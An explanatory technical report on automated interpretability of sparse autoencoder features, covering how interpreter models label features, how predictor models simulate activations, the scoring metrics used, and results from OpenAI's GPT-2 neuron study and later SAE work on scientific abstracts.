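# Automated interpretability of sparse autoencoder features: labelling a feature and predicting when it fires

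## What is labelled and what is predicted

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe in words what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. In this report, those parts are features, which a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network, extracts from the internal state of a larger model. One language model, the interpreter, reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a short label for it, such as "Cosmic Microwave Background". Another, the predictor, receives the label and some new texts and predicts where the feature will be active. The label gets a higher score when these predictions are more accurate.

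O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried stronger and weaker models for both writing labels and predicting activations, and suggested that prediction is the harder step. If they are right, a low score may often be due to a weak predictor, even when the label is good.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it turns every token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, so the natural way to learn what the vector encodes is to collect the texts on which each neuron is most active. This sometimes works, because some neurons have a single meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that such neurons can sit in the same layer as neurons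 without a single meaning. But most neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so any accurate label for it would be long.

The usual explanation for why single neurons are hard to interpret is superposition, the subject of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another. A model that represents more than *d* concepts has to let their directions overlap, and each neuron then carries a share of several concepts. The overlap causes interference, because a strong signal along one direction also registers faintly along its neighbours. This does little harm as long as each concept is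 rare, since neighbouring concepts then seldom occur together. Superposition may not be the full explanation, though. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE searches for the directions themselves. Its input is one of the model's internal vectors, $x$, with $d$ entries. An encoder turns $x$ into a longer vector $h$ with $n$ entries, almost all of them zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from this sparse code alone:

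$$h = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d h + b_d$$

Here $W_e$ and $W_d$ are weight matrices, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are vectors of constants, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. If $w_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_d$, the second equation becomes $\hat{x} = b_d + h_1 w_1 + \dots + h_n w_n$. Feature $i$ therefore has a fixed direction, $w_i$, and an activation, $h_i$, which depends on the input and is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction. The feature fires when $h_i$ is above zero.

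Researchers train encoder and decoder together to make the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ small, and they need some further device to keep the code sparse. The SAEs that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained for *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* set negative values to zero and pay a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. The penalty has a side effect: it pushes every activation below its proper value. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this with a TopK rule, which O'Neill and colleagues also use. With $z = W_e x + b_e$ for the encoder's raw output,

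$$h_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } z \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $k = 2$, raw values of 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 become 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.7. So a TopK feature can fail to fire on a text that contains its concept because other features had larger values, and a predictor that has only the label has no information about those values.

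O'Neill and colleagues represented each scientific paper's abstract as a vector of 1,536 numbers. They mainly used SAEs with 3,072 to 9,216 features, of which 16 to 64 fire on any one abstract. Gao and colleagues trained a much larger SAE, with 16 million features, on GPT-4. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *DECODE* that SAEs typically have 16,384 to 262,144 features, which they consider too many to inspect by hand.

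Training involves no labels, so the features have numbers instead of names. Some correspond to plain topics and others to less obvious patterns. One astronomy feature in O'Neill and colleagues' collection responds to papers that criticise or refute a theory. Its activation was 0.29 on the abstract of "What if string theory has no de Sitter vacua?" and 0.21 on that of "No evidence of mass segregation in massive young clusters". The two papers have hardly any subject matter in common, so an interpreter has to notice their shared critical stance to label the feature.

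### One feature from text to score

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) present their open-source version of the whole procedure and illustrate it with a feature related to going back. They first run the subject model (the model under study) and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature fires. This feature fires in passages such as "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat".

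The interpreter then gets a selection of these passages. Paulo and colleagues' standard set-up uses 40, each 32 tokens long, with markers around the tokens on which the feature fires and a list of their activations underneath. For the going-back feature, the interpreter's label described prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context".

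The predictor was given this label and five passages that the interpreter was not given. Three of them contain the phrases "needed to go back", "the term 'regression'" and "game species were driven"; the other two mention a baritone and some students. The predictor predicted that the feature would fire on the first three and not on the last two. The next step is to check what the feature did on those five passages and score how well the predictions agree.

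Papers use different names for the two roles. O'Neill and colleagues call them "interpreter" and "predictor". Paulo and colleagues and Kim and colleagues use "explainer" and "scorer". A predictor that estimates activation strengths is often called a "simulator".

We check a label indirectly, by predicting activations, because nobody has a list of correct labels to check against. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) argue in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that a label should be a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. We can test such an approximation by trying it on inputs, which should be new because a label may fit only the passages it was based on. Bricken and colleagues also hid the feature's true activations from the predicting model, so that any success had to come from the label.

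A simpler check would be to ask people whether the label fits the texts on which the feature fires most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this detects only labels that are too narrow, since a sufficiently broad label fits everything. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" fits all those texts, and only a text such as "the bus stop", on which the feature does not fire, would show that the label is too broad.

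A weakness of prediction is that a low score can have several causes. Kim and colleagues point out that the feature may be muddled or the label may be poor, and that the score alone does not show which. The predictor can also misapply a good label. One way to separate the label's effect on the score from the predictor's is to exchange the models in the labelling and predicting roles, as O'Neill and colleagues did.

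### Whether, where and how strongly

Researchers have used three tests of a predictor: whether it can tell if a feature fires anywhere in a passage (detection), which token the feature fires on (fuzzing), and how strongly it fires (simulation). Correct strengths for every token would also show whether and where the feature fires. A correct yes in detection shows only that it fires somewhere in the passage.

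The same label can work well for one prediction task and badly for another. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9b, an open model from Google, whose label is about linking verbs, which connect a subject with further details about it, typically in formal or descriptive writing. The label scored 0.9 when the predictor had to judge whether the feature fired on tokens the researchers had marked. It scored only 0.43 when the predictor had to pick out the passages where the feature fired, a test on which a random label gets about 0.5. Linking verbs appear in nearly all prose, so the label did little to distinguish one passage from another.

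Another of their features fires in web addresses that contain query parameters. It scored 0.97 on marked tokens but only 0.19 on strengths. The second score is a correlation, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the gap clearly arises because recognising a web address was enough when the tokens were already marked, whereas predicting strengths required working out which parts of the address the feature responds to.

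Even a correct label can be insufficient to predict exactly which tokens a feature fires on. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of their training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature fires, so "Arabic script" is a good label. Yet in their examples the feature repeatedly doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different feature fires instead. A predictor given this label would choose the right passages but wrongly predict that the feature fires on those tokens.

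O'Neill and colleagues' SAE works on a single vector for each abstract, so each feature has one activation for the entire text and there is no location within the text to predict. Their predictor gives its confidence that the feature fires, which is not an estimate of how strongly it fires.

### Measures of agreement

For graded predictions the usual measure is the Pearson correlation. If $a_i$ is the true activation on item $i$ (a text or a token), $p_i$ the prediction, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{p}$ their averages, then

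$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(p_i - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}}$$

Pearson correlation is 1 when predictions and activations lie on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when the line falls. Among the labels Cunningham and colleagues scored, one for the letter W and words that begin with it reached 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" reached 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" got −0.11, which is no better than having no label. The correlation ignores scale and offset, so a predictor that always gives half the true activation still scores 1. If the predictor gives the same value everywhere, the denominator is zero and $r$ is undefined. Bricken and colleagues, who used a rank-based version, counted such cases as 0.

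For yes-or-no predictions, let TP be the number of items on which the predictor correctly says that the feature fires, FP the number of its false alarms and FN the number of firings it misses. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Precision ignores missed firings, and recall ignores false alarms. F1, their harmonic mean, takes account of both:

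$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

It ignores the items on which the predictor rightly expects silence, and it makes no difference between a confident yes and a hesitant one.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the predictor's confidence $s$ to rank the items. Over all pairs of one firing item $i$ and one silent item $j$, it is the share in which the firing item ranks higher, with ties counting half:

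$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{+}\,n_{-}} \sum_{i\ \text{fires}} \; \sum_{j\ \text{silent}} \left( [s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}[s_i = s_j] \right)$$

Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of firing and silent items, and a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. AUROC does not depend on how rare the firing items are.

Oikarinen and colleagues compare measures on a toy example. A neuron fires on pets, and the test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. In the table, each label predicts that the neuron fires on the pictures the label applies to. The precision and recall values come from their paper, and the other columns follow from the formulas.

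| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC | Pearson *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | undefined |

Precision alone cannot distinguish the correct label from "dog", which is too narrow, and recall alone cannot distinguish it from "animal", which is too broad. AUROC does well in this example, where half of the pictures make the neuron fire, but most of the SAE features that Paulo and colleagues examined are active in less than 0.1 percent of their data. Suppose that a feature fires on 100 passages out of 100,000 and that its label fits those 100 and 100 others. Precision is then 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, but AUROC is 0.9995 because the extra passages are such a small share of the 99,900 on which the feature doesn't fire. Oikarinen and colleagues ran a similar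 test on real neurons and other units, randomly doubling the number of inputs to which a correct label applied. F1 fell noticeably for 99.8 percent of the units, Pearson correlation for 99.9 percent, and AUROC for 59 percent.

Precision and F1 depend on the share of test passages that make the feature fire. A natural sample would contain almost no such passages, so testers add them deliberately. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, uses 14 passages per feature, ten random and four selected for their activation. Paulo and colleagues use 100 firing and 100 silent passages to compare ways of writing labels. On an even mix like theirs, a predictor that identifies every firing passage but also wrongly predicts firing on 5 percent of the silent ones has a precision of 0.95. On natural text where one passage in a thousand makes the feature fire, its precision would be about 0.02.

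## GPT-4 labelling and simulating the neurons of GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method of scoring a label by predicting activations from it in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023). They used GPT-4 both to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and to predict their activations. They labelled 307,200 single neurons (6,400 in each of 48 layers) rather than SAE features.

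Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, and most later work labels SAE features instead of neurons. But that work reuses much of the experiment's procedure, and the experiment gave the first evidence on whether labelling or simulating limits the score.

### From excerpts to a label

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI chose the texts. OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, it then took the five excerpts that contained the highest activations. It also tried giving the interpreter random excerpts, but top-activating ones produced better labels.

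GPT-4 received each excerpt as a list, with one token and its activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, on each line. The prompt also contained a few worked examples of other neurons with their labels. Lee and colleagues counted an average of 2,338 tokens per prompt. GPT-4 completed the prompt with a short description of what the neuron responds to.

### Reading a prediction from the probabilities of digits

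The predictor's prompt contains the label, some worked examples and the information that activations run from 0 to 10 and are mostly 0. For each token of a new excerpt, the predictor has to supply the number. A language model's direct output is a probability for every possible next token, so one can look up how much probability it gives to "0", "1" and so on up to "10". If $q_t(v)$ is the probability of the number $v$ as the activation of token $t$, the prediction is the weighted average

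$$p_t = \frac{\sum_{v=0}^{10} v\, q_t(v)}{\sum_{v=0}^{10} q_t(v)}$$

The denominator corrects for any probability the model gives to tokens other than these numbers. If the probabilities are 10 percent for 0, 70 percent for 1 and 20 percent for 2, the prediction is 1.1.

Averaging keeps information that the single most likely number would lose. If the predictor assigns a probability of 80 percent to 0 and 20 percent to 10, the average is 2 and the most likely number is 0. Because most activations are 0, the most likely number would often be 0 for every token in the test, and the correlation would then be undefined.

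The straightforward way to collect these probabilities is to give the predictor the text up to each token and have it predict that token's activation, so an excerpt of 64 tokens takes 64 requests. Bills and colleagues also devised a shortcut that takes a single request. They put the whole excerpt into the prompt in the usual list format, with "unknown" in place of every activation. The predictor doesn't have to generate any text, because a language model computes a probability distribution for the next token at every position of its prompt, even where the prompt already contains that token. Wherever "unknown" comes next, the researchers read off the probabilities of the eleven numbers instead. These probabilities are meaningful because the activations in the worked examples are "unknown" up to some point and actual numbers from there on, so a number could plausibly follow at any position.

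The shortcut works only if the researcher can see the probabilities that the model gives to tokens inside the prompt. OpenAI's public interface provided them for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4. Cunningham and colleagues, who applied the method to SAE features a few months later, therefore had GPT-4 write the labels and GPT-3.5 predict activations from them. Lee and colleagues also had to use a version of GPT-3.5 as their predictor. Scores from these two studies are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, and the weaker predictor may have lowered them.

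Open models give full access to the probabilities, but the shortcut can still fail. Chen (2026) used it with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. In 21 of 100 trial excerpts, there was at least one position where none of the 20 most probable tokens was a number, so Chen collected the top 100 instead. Another solution is to have the predictor write out its numbers. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) does this with Google's Gemini Flash, using a prompt that allows decimals such as 3.5.

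### Random texts and top-activating texts

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations, computed over the tokens of all test excerpts together. It depends heavily on the choice of excerpts. The score on random excerpts measures how well the label accounts for the neuron in ordinary text, but most neurons fire rarely. Cunningham and colleagues tested each feature on 640 tokens and point out that a random sample of this size would probably contain no strong activations except for the most common features.

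Bills and colleagues therefore also used "top-and-random" scoring, in which half of the excerpts are top-activating and half are random. Another reason was that a polysemantic neuron may have no short description that fits everything it does, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*. A label that describes only the neuron's strongest activations can still get a high top-and-random score, and these scores were higher than scores on random text.

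The labels' scores were low, averaging about 0.15 according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and the average fell in later layers. In its summary, OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 percent of the total, had labels scoring at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons "are not very interesting".

A predictor can earn a top-and-random score in two ways: by recognising which excerpts are the relevant ones, and by finding the right tokens within them. Chen separates the two with an identity:

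$$r = \eta\,\hat\eta\, r_b + \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\; r_w$$

Here $r_b$ is the correlation between the true and predicted averages of the excerpts, and $r_w$ is the correlation that remains after subtracting each excerpt's average from its tokens' values. $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between excerpts, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that gives all tokens of an excerpt the same value has $\hat\eta = 1$, so the second term vanishes and its score is $r_b\,\eta$. Its highest possible score is $\eta$, which it reaches if it predicts each excerpt's true average.

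Chen calculated this ceiling for 400 of the GPT-2 neurons. It averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's predictions averaged 0.160. Even a rule that predicts 1 throughout the five top-activating excerpts and 0 everywhere else averaged 0.227, and it scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. The rule relies on information GPT-4 was not given, which is which excerpts were the top ones. But GPT-4 had a label that was supposed to identify those excerpts, and it could also have improved its score by predicting which tokens within an excerpt activated the neuron. For a neuron with $\eta = 0.288$, only about 8 percent of the variance lies between excerpts, so most of the variation to predict was within them.

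### Checking the correlation by ablation

A high correlation does not show whether the remaining errors matter to the subject model. Bills and colleagues tested this with ablation scoring, in which they replace the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 is running and measure how much its output changes. The predictions first have to be converted from the 0-to-10 scale to the neuron's own units. Atkinson and Feucht give the score as

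$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

In this formula, $m(x)$ is GPT-2's next-token probabilities on text $x$, and $m(x, n = s(x))$ is the same probabilities when the predictions $s(x)$ replace the activations of neuron $n$. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over the positions in the text. The denominator is a baseline that fixes the neuron at its mean activation $\mu$. If the average divergence is 0.02 with the predicted activations and 0.10 with the constant mean, the score is 0.8. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions that do no better than the constant mean.

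Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute because GPT-2 has to run again with the altered neuron. Bills and colleagues found that correlation scores tracked ablation scores reasonably well, and they used correlation for most of their results.

They also considered that a label might help GPT-4 predict a neuron's activations without making sense to people, for example by working as a kind of code. They compared the scores with human judgements and found that people preferred the higher-scoring labels.

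### Larger interpreters, predictors and subject models

Bills and colleagues varied the size of the interpreter, the predictor and the subject model. The average score rose slowly with larger interpreters, and larger predictors simulated neurons better. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did, and Atkinson and Feucht report that the predictor also remained below human performance. Scores fell steeply with larger subject models, which OpenAI tentatively attributes to later layers being harder to explain.

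So the experiment found room for improvement in both roles and did not show that prediction was the harder one. A further result suggests that the neurons limited the scores more than either role did. Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that GPT-4 could explain well. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it and predict its activations, and then adjusted the direction to increase its correlation with those predictions. After repeating these steps, they reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's single neurons with the same interpreter and predictor. The comparison favours the directions, because the search selected them for being easy for this predictor, but it shows that GPT-4 could label and simulate a suitable unit well.

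Lee and colleagues measured the effect of changing the interpreter alone. They kept GPT-3.5 as the predictor and had both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write labels, using OpenAI's original prompt and several new ones. The simplest new prompt, Summary, shows the plain excerpt followed by a list of its highly activating tokens. Five of the researchers also rated labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. The ratings in the table are for "interpretable" neurons, which are those whose original OpenAI score was above 0.35.

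| Prompt | Interpreter | Score, random neurons | Score, interpretable neurons | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-3.5 | 0.096 | 0.242 | 3.49 |
| Original | GPT-4 | 0.121 | 0.228 | 4.37 |
| Summary | GPT-3.5 | 0.125 | 0.293 | 4.31 |
| Summary | GPT-4 | 0.124 | 0.225 | 4.40 |

On random neurons, GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was 0.025 with the original prompt and disappeared with the simpler one. Apparently, the format of the activations was harder for GPT-3.5 than describing them.

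For the interpretable neurons, with the original prompt, the raters put GPT-4's labels almost a full point above GPT-3.5's, yet GPT-4's labels had a slightly lower simulation score. The GPT-3.5 predictor may have been too weak to use the better labels, which would support O'Neill and colleagues' claim. Or the raters may have rewarded labels that looked right beside the displayed activations but were too broad to predict from. Part of the difference may also come from the choice of neurons, since GPT-3.5's labels were tested on 20 neurons per layer and GPT-4's on 10.

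Chen made the opposite change, keeping GPT-4's labels and excerpts for the 400 neurons but replacing the predictor with Jev, a commercial model from 2026 that chooses among fixed answer options instead of generating text. Jev's average correlation was 0.197, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, and it did better on 256 of the neurons. When Chen shuffled the labels among the neurons, Jev's correlation dropped to 0.017, so the labels did carry information about their neurons.

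Telling excerpts apart accounted for 0.027 of Jev's 0.037 gain, and predictions within excerpts accounted for the other 0.010. Jev was no better than GPT-4 in rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. Jev is a different type of model from GPT-4, not just a stronger one, so this doesn't prove that prediction had reached its limit. A predictor trained for the task might do better. But on these neurons, replacing either the interpreter or the predictor changed the average score by only a few hundredths, whereas replacing the neurons with well-chosen directions changed it by more than half a point.

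### An audit of the best-scoring labels

OpenAI says a score of at least 0.8 means that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined how accurate such labels are. They counted about 1,700 neurons with scores this high in OpenAI's data and randomly sampled 300.

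For each neuron, they built two sets of test sentences. To find false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. To find missed firings, they searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 percent of them valid and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

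The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. On average, a neuron did not fire on about a third of the phrases its label described, and the label did not cover half of the phrases on which the neuron fired. The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for labels paired with random neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about a class on Wednesday but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

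These figures depend on what counts as firing. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so a faint response counted as much as a strong one. The simulation score is a correlation, which depends mostly on the large values. A label that correctly describes only a neuron's strong activations can therefore have a high simulation score and low recall.

Low precision has another cause, which the paper illustrates with an invented neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label predicts is wrong. The simulation test uses five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. The top five all contain "2000", so the error can show up only if "2001" happens to occur in a random excerpt. If a share $p$ of the corpus contains "2001", the probability of this is

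$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the test would miss the error 99.5 percent of the time, and in those cases a perfect predictor would give the wrong label a perfect score. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source tools for labelling features, points out the same weakness with the overly broad label "stop".

Across the 300 audited neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it did not help to identify the better labels. All 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation, so a label scoring 0.8 may still be better than one scoring 0.1. However, a high score is weak evidence that a label is accurate. A stronger predictor would not solve this, because the problem is the choice of test texts. The audit found the errors by testing phrases chosen to fit each label, and a small random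 sample would rarely contain such phrases.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 uses these neurons for the concepts in their labels. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, then giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran such tests on numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which cover 27 percent of OpenAI's labels. They ranked neurons by the simulation scores of the relevant labels and replaced the activations of the top-ranked ones. On most tasks, this changed the answer about as often as replacing the activations of randomly chosen neurons. Neurons selected directly for firing on the relevant words had a much larger effect, but only when hundreds were replaced, and they found no task in which a single neuron was enough.

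## An interpreter and a predictor on scientific abstracts, and how their scores are computed

O'Neill and colleagues gave their models an easier task than OpenAI had given GPT-4. Their predictor only had to determine whether an SAE feature fires on the abstract of a scientific paper, while GPT-4 had to predict a number for every token. Their correlations were several times higher than OpenAI's, but the two kinds of correlation measure different things.

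### The abstracts and the SAEs

The texts are 271,492 abstracts on astrophysics and 153,146 on machine learning, with 330 papers in both collections. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model turned each abstract into an embedding, a single vector that represents the meaning of the whole text. Texts on similar subjects get similar embeddings, which is why search engines use embeddings.

O'Neill and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the two fields. Their release page, *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientific Paper Embeddings*, lists four values of $k$, the number of features that fire on each abstract, and five values of $n$, the total number of features. Most of the analysis concerns three combinations of $k$ and $n$, named SAE16, SAE32 and SAE64 after their values of $k$.

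| SAE | $k$ | $n$ | Error, astrophysics | Error, machine learning | Mean activation, astrophysics | Mean activation, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE16 | 16 | 3,072 | 0.226 | 0.228 | 0.126 | 0.133 |
| SAE32 | 32 | 6,144 | 0.160 | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| SAE64 | 64 | 9,216 | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.054 | 0.055 |

The error is the SAE's squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the average embedding. SAE16 therefore accounts for about 77 percent of the variation in the embeddings, and SAE64 for about 88 percent. The mean activation covers only the abstracts on which a feature fires.

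Since $k$ of the $n$ features fire on each abstract, the average feature fires on a fraction $k/n$ of the abstracts. For SAE16 this is about 0.5 percent, or roughly 1,400 abstracts in astrophysics and 800 in machine learning.

### How GPT-4o writes a label

The interpreter is GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024. For each feature, it receives the five abstracts with the highest activations, those activation values, and some random abstracts on which the feature does not fire.

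The prompt describes the feature as a neuron in a language model trained on papers from the field and sets out four steps. GPT-4o first lists the topics, themes and methods that the top abstracts share, at different levels of generality, giving more weight to abstracts with higher activations. It then removes any that also occur in the abstracts that do not activate the neuron. Next, it decides which remaining candidate is most likely to activate the neuron, and at what level of generality. Finally, it states this concept in one to eight words.

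The third step includes an instruction to use Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Five abstracts from a narrow field have a lot in common, so many descriptions will fit them, including contrived ones that string several details together. O'Neill and colleagues found that including this instruction increased performance significantly. The improvement came from better labelling, because the predictor's prompt doesn't mention Occam's razor.

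Abstracts on which a feature doesn't fire help rule out candidate labels only if some of them are close to the feature's topic. One astrophysics feature has the label "X-ray reflection spectra", and its top abstracts include one about measuring the spin of black holes. If the feature doesn't fire on an abstract about merging black holes, that rules out the label "black holes". But a random astrophysics abstract is more likely to be about something else, and then it rules out neither label.

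### How GPT-4o-mini predicts from the label

The predictor is GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. It receives the label and a single abstract, with no worked examples, and reasons step by step about whether the feature will fire. Its prompt instructions are to use its best judgement when a topic in the abstract is close to the label but not an exact match, and not to speculate about topics absent from the abstract.

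GPT-4o-mini then outputs a confidence between −1 and 1, where 1 means full confidence that the feature fires, −1 means full confidence that it is silent, and values near 0 mean uncertainty. OpenAI had calculated its predictions from the probabilities its predictor assigned to the numbers 0 to 10, so the predictor did not have to put its uncertainty in writing. Here, the prediction also depends on how GPT-4o-mini converts its uncertainty into a number.

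O'Neill and colleagues test each feature on six random abstracts, three on which it fires and three on which it doesn't. They send each abstract in a separate request, whereas Bricken and colleagues put several texts into one. GPT-4o-mini therefore cannot compare the six abstracts, and its prompt doesn't mention that the feature fires on half of them. Scoring all 9,216 features of one SAE64 takes 55,296 requests. O'Neill and colleagues cite cost as their reason for using three abstracts of each kind instead of five.

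The interpreter bases its label on the five abstracts with the highest activations, but the three firing abstracts in the predictor's test can come from anywhere among the hundreds or thousands on which the feature fires. The concept may be only a minor topic in many of these, so a label that describes the top five perfectly can still give the predictor little help in recognising a weak activation. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not use the full range of activations and may miss "nuanced patterns" in a feature's behaviour.

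### Correlation with a yes-or-no truth

Before computing the correlation, O'Neill and colleagues replace each activation with +1 if the feature fires and −1 if it doesn't, so abstracts with activations of 0.38 and 0.01 both count as +1. The Pearson correlation therefore measures how well GPT-4o-mini predicts whether a feature fires, not how strongly it fires. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical search, likewise correlates a model's probability with a yes-or-no ground truth.

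With three firing and three silent abstracts, the general formula for $r$ simplifies to

$$r = \frac{\bar{c}_{+} - \bar{c}_{-}}{2\,s}$$

Here $\bar{c}_{+}$ and $\bar{c}_{-}$ are the average confidences on the firing and silent abstracts, and $s$ is the standard deviation of all six confidences (the square root of their average squared distance from the mean). The correlation is high if the two groups are far apart compared with the overall spread. The squared correlation is the share of the variance in confidence that lies between the groups, so differences within a group always lower the score.

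Differences in confidence within a group count against the predictor even when they are justified. Suppose a feature's activations on the three firing abstracts are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.04, and GPT-4o-mini's confidences are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The confidences are exactly proportional to the activations, but they are scored against a true label of +1 for all three abstracts.

### Working out both scores by hand

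For F1, a confidence above 0 counts as a prediction that the feature fires, and anything else as a prediction that it doesn't. Since $r$ also depends on the size of the confidence, one predictor can have the higher F1 while another has the higher $r$.

Take the confidences above and add −0.1, −0.9 and −0.1 for the three silent abstracts. All six are on the correct side of 0, so F1 is 1. The group averages are 0.367 and −0.367, and the overall mean is 0. The squares of the confidences add up to 1.66, which gives

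$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1.66}{6}} \approx 0.526, \qquad r = \frac{0.367 + 0.367}{2 \times 0.526} \approx 0.70$$

Now suppose that a second predictor gives 0.9, 0.8 and −0.2 for the firing abstracts and −0.9, −0.8 and −0.9 for the silent ones. It misses one of the firing abstracts, so TP is 2, FP is 0, FN is 1 and F1 is 4/5. The group averages are 0.5 and −0.867, and the standard deviation is 0.769:

$$r = \frac{0.5 + 0.867}{2 \times 0.769} \approx 0.89$$

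The second predictor makes a mistake and the first doesn't, but the second has the higher correlation because it is nearly certain about the five abstracts it gets right and only mildly wrong about the sixth. The table shows three more patterns of answers.

| Predictor's answers | Firing abstracts | Silent abstracts | F1 | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct, confidence uneven | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | −0.1, −0.9, −0.1 | 1 | 0.70 |
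| One mild miss, otherwise confident | 0.9, 0.8, −0.2 | −0.9, −0.8, −0.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| All correct, equally hesitant | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always yes, slightly less sure on silent ones | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Always the same yes | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.67 | undefined |

The correlation falls when the predictor is more confident about some abstracts than about others of the same kind. Even with all six answers correct, $r$ can be as low as about 0.45 if one confidence is large and the other five are close to 0. Low confidence alone does not lower the correlation, as the third row shows.

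The fourth row shows the opposite problem. This predictor wrongly has the feature firing on all three silent abstracts, but it still gets a perfect score because it ranks the two groups correctly and the offset doesn't affect $r$. Whether it deserves that score depends on the purpose. The label evidently helped it separate the groups, but anyone using the predictor's yes-or-no answers would get three false alarms.

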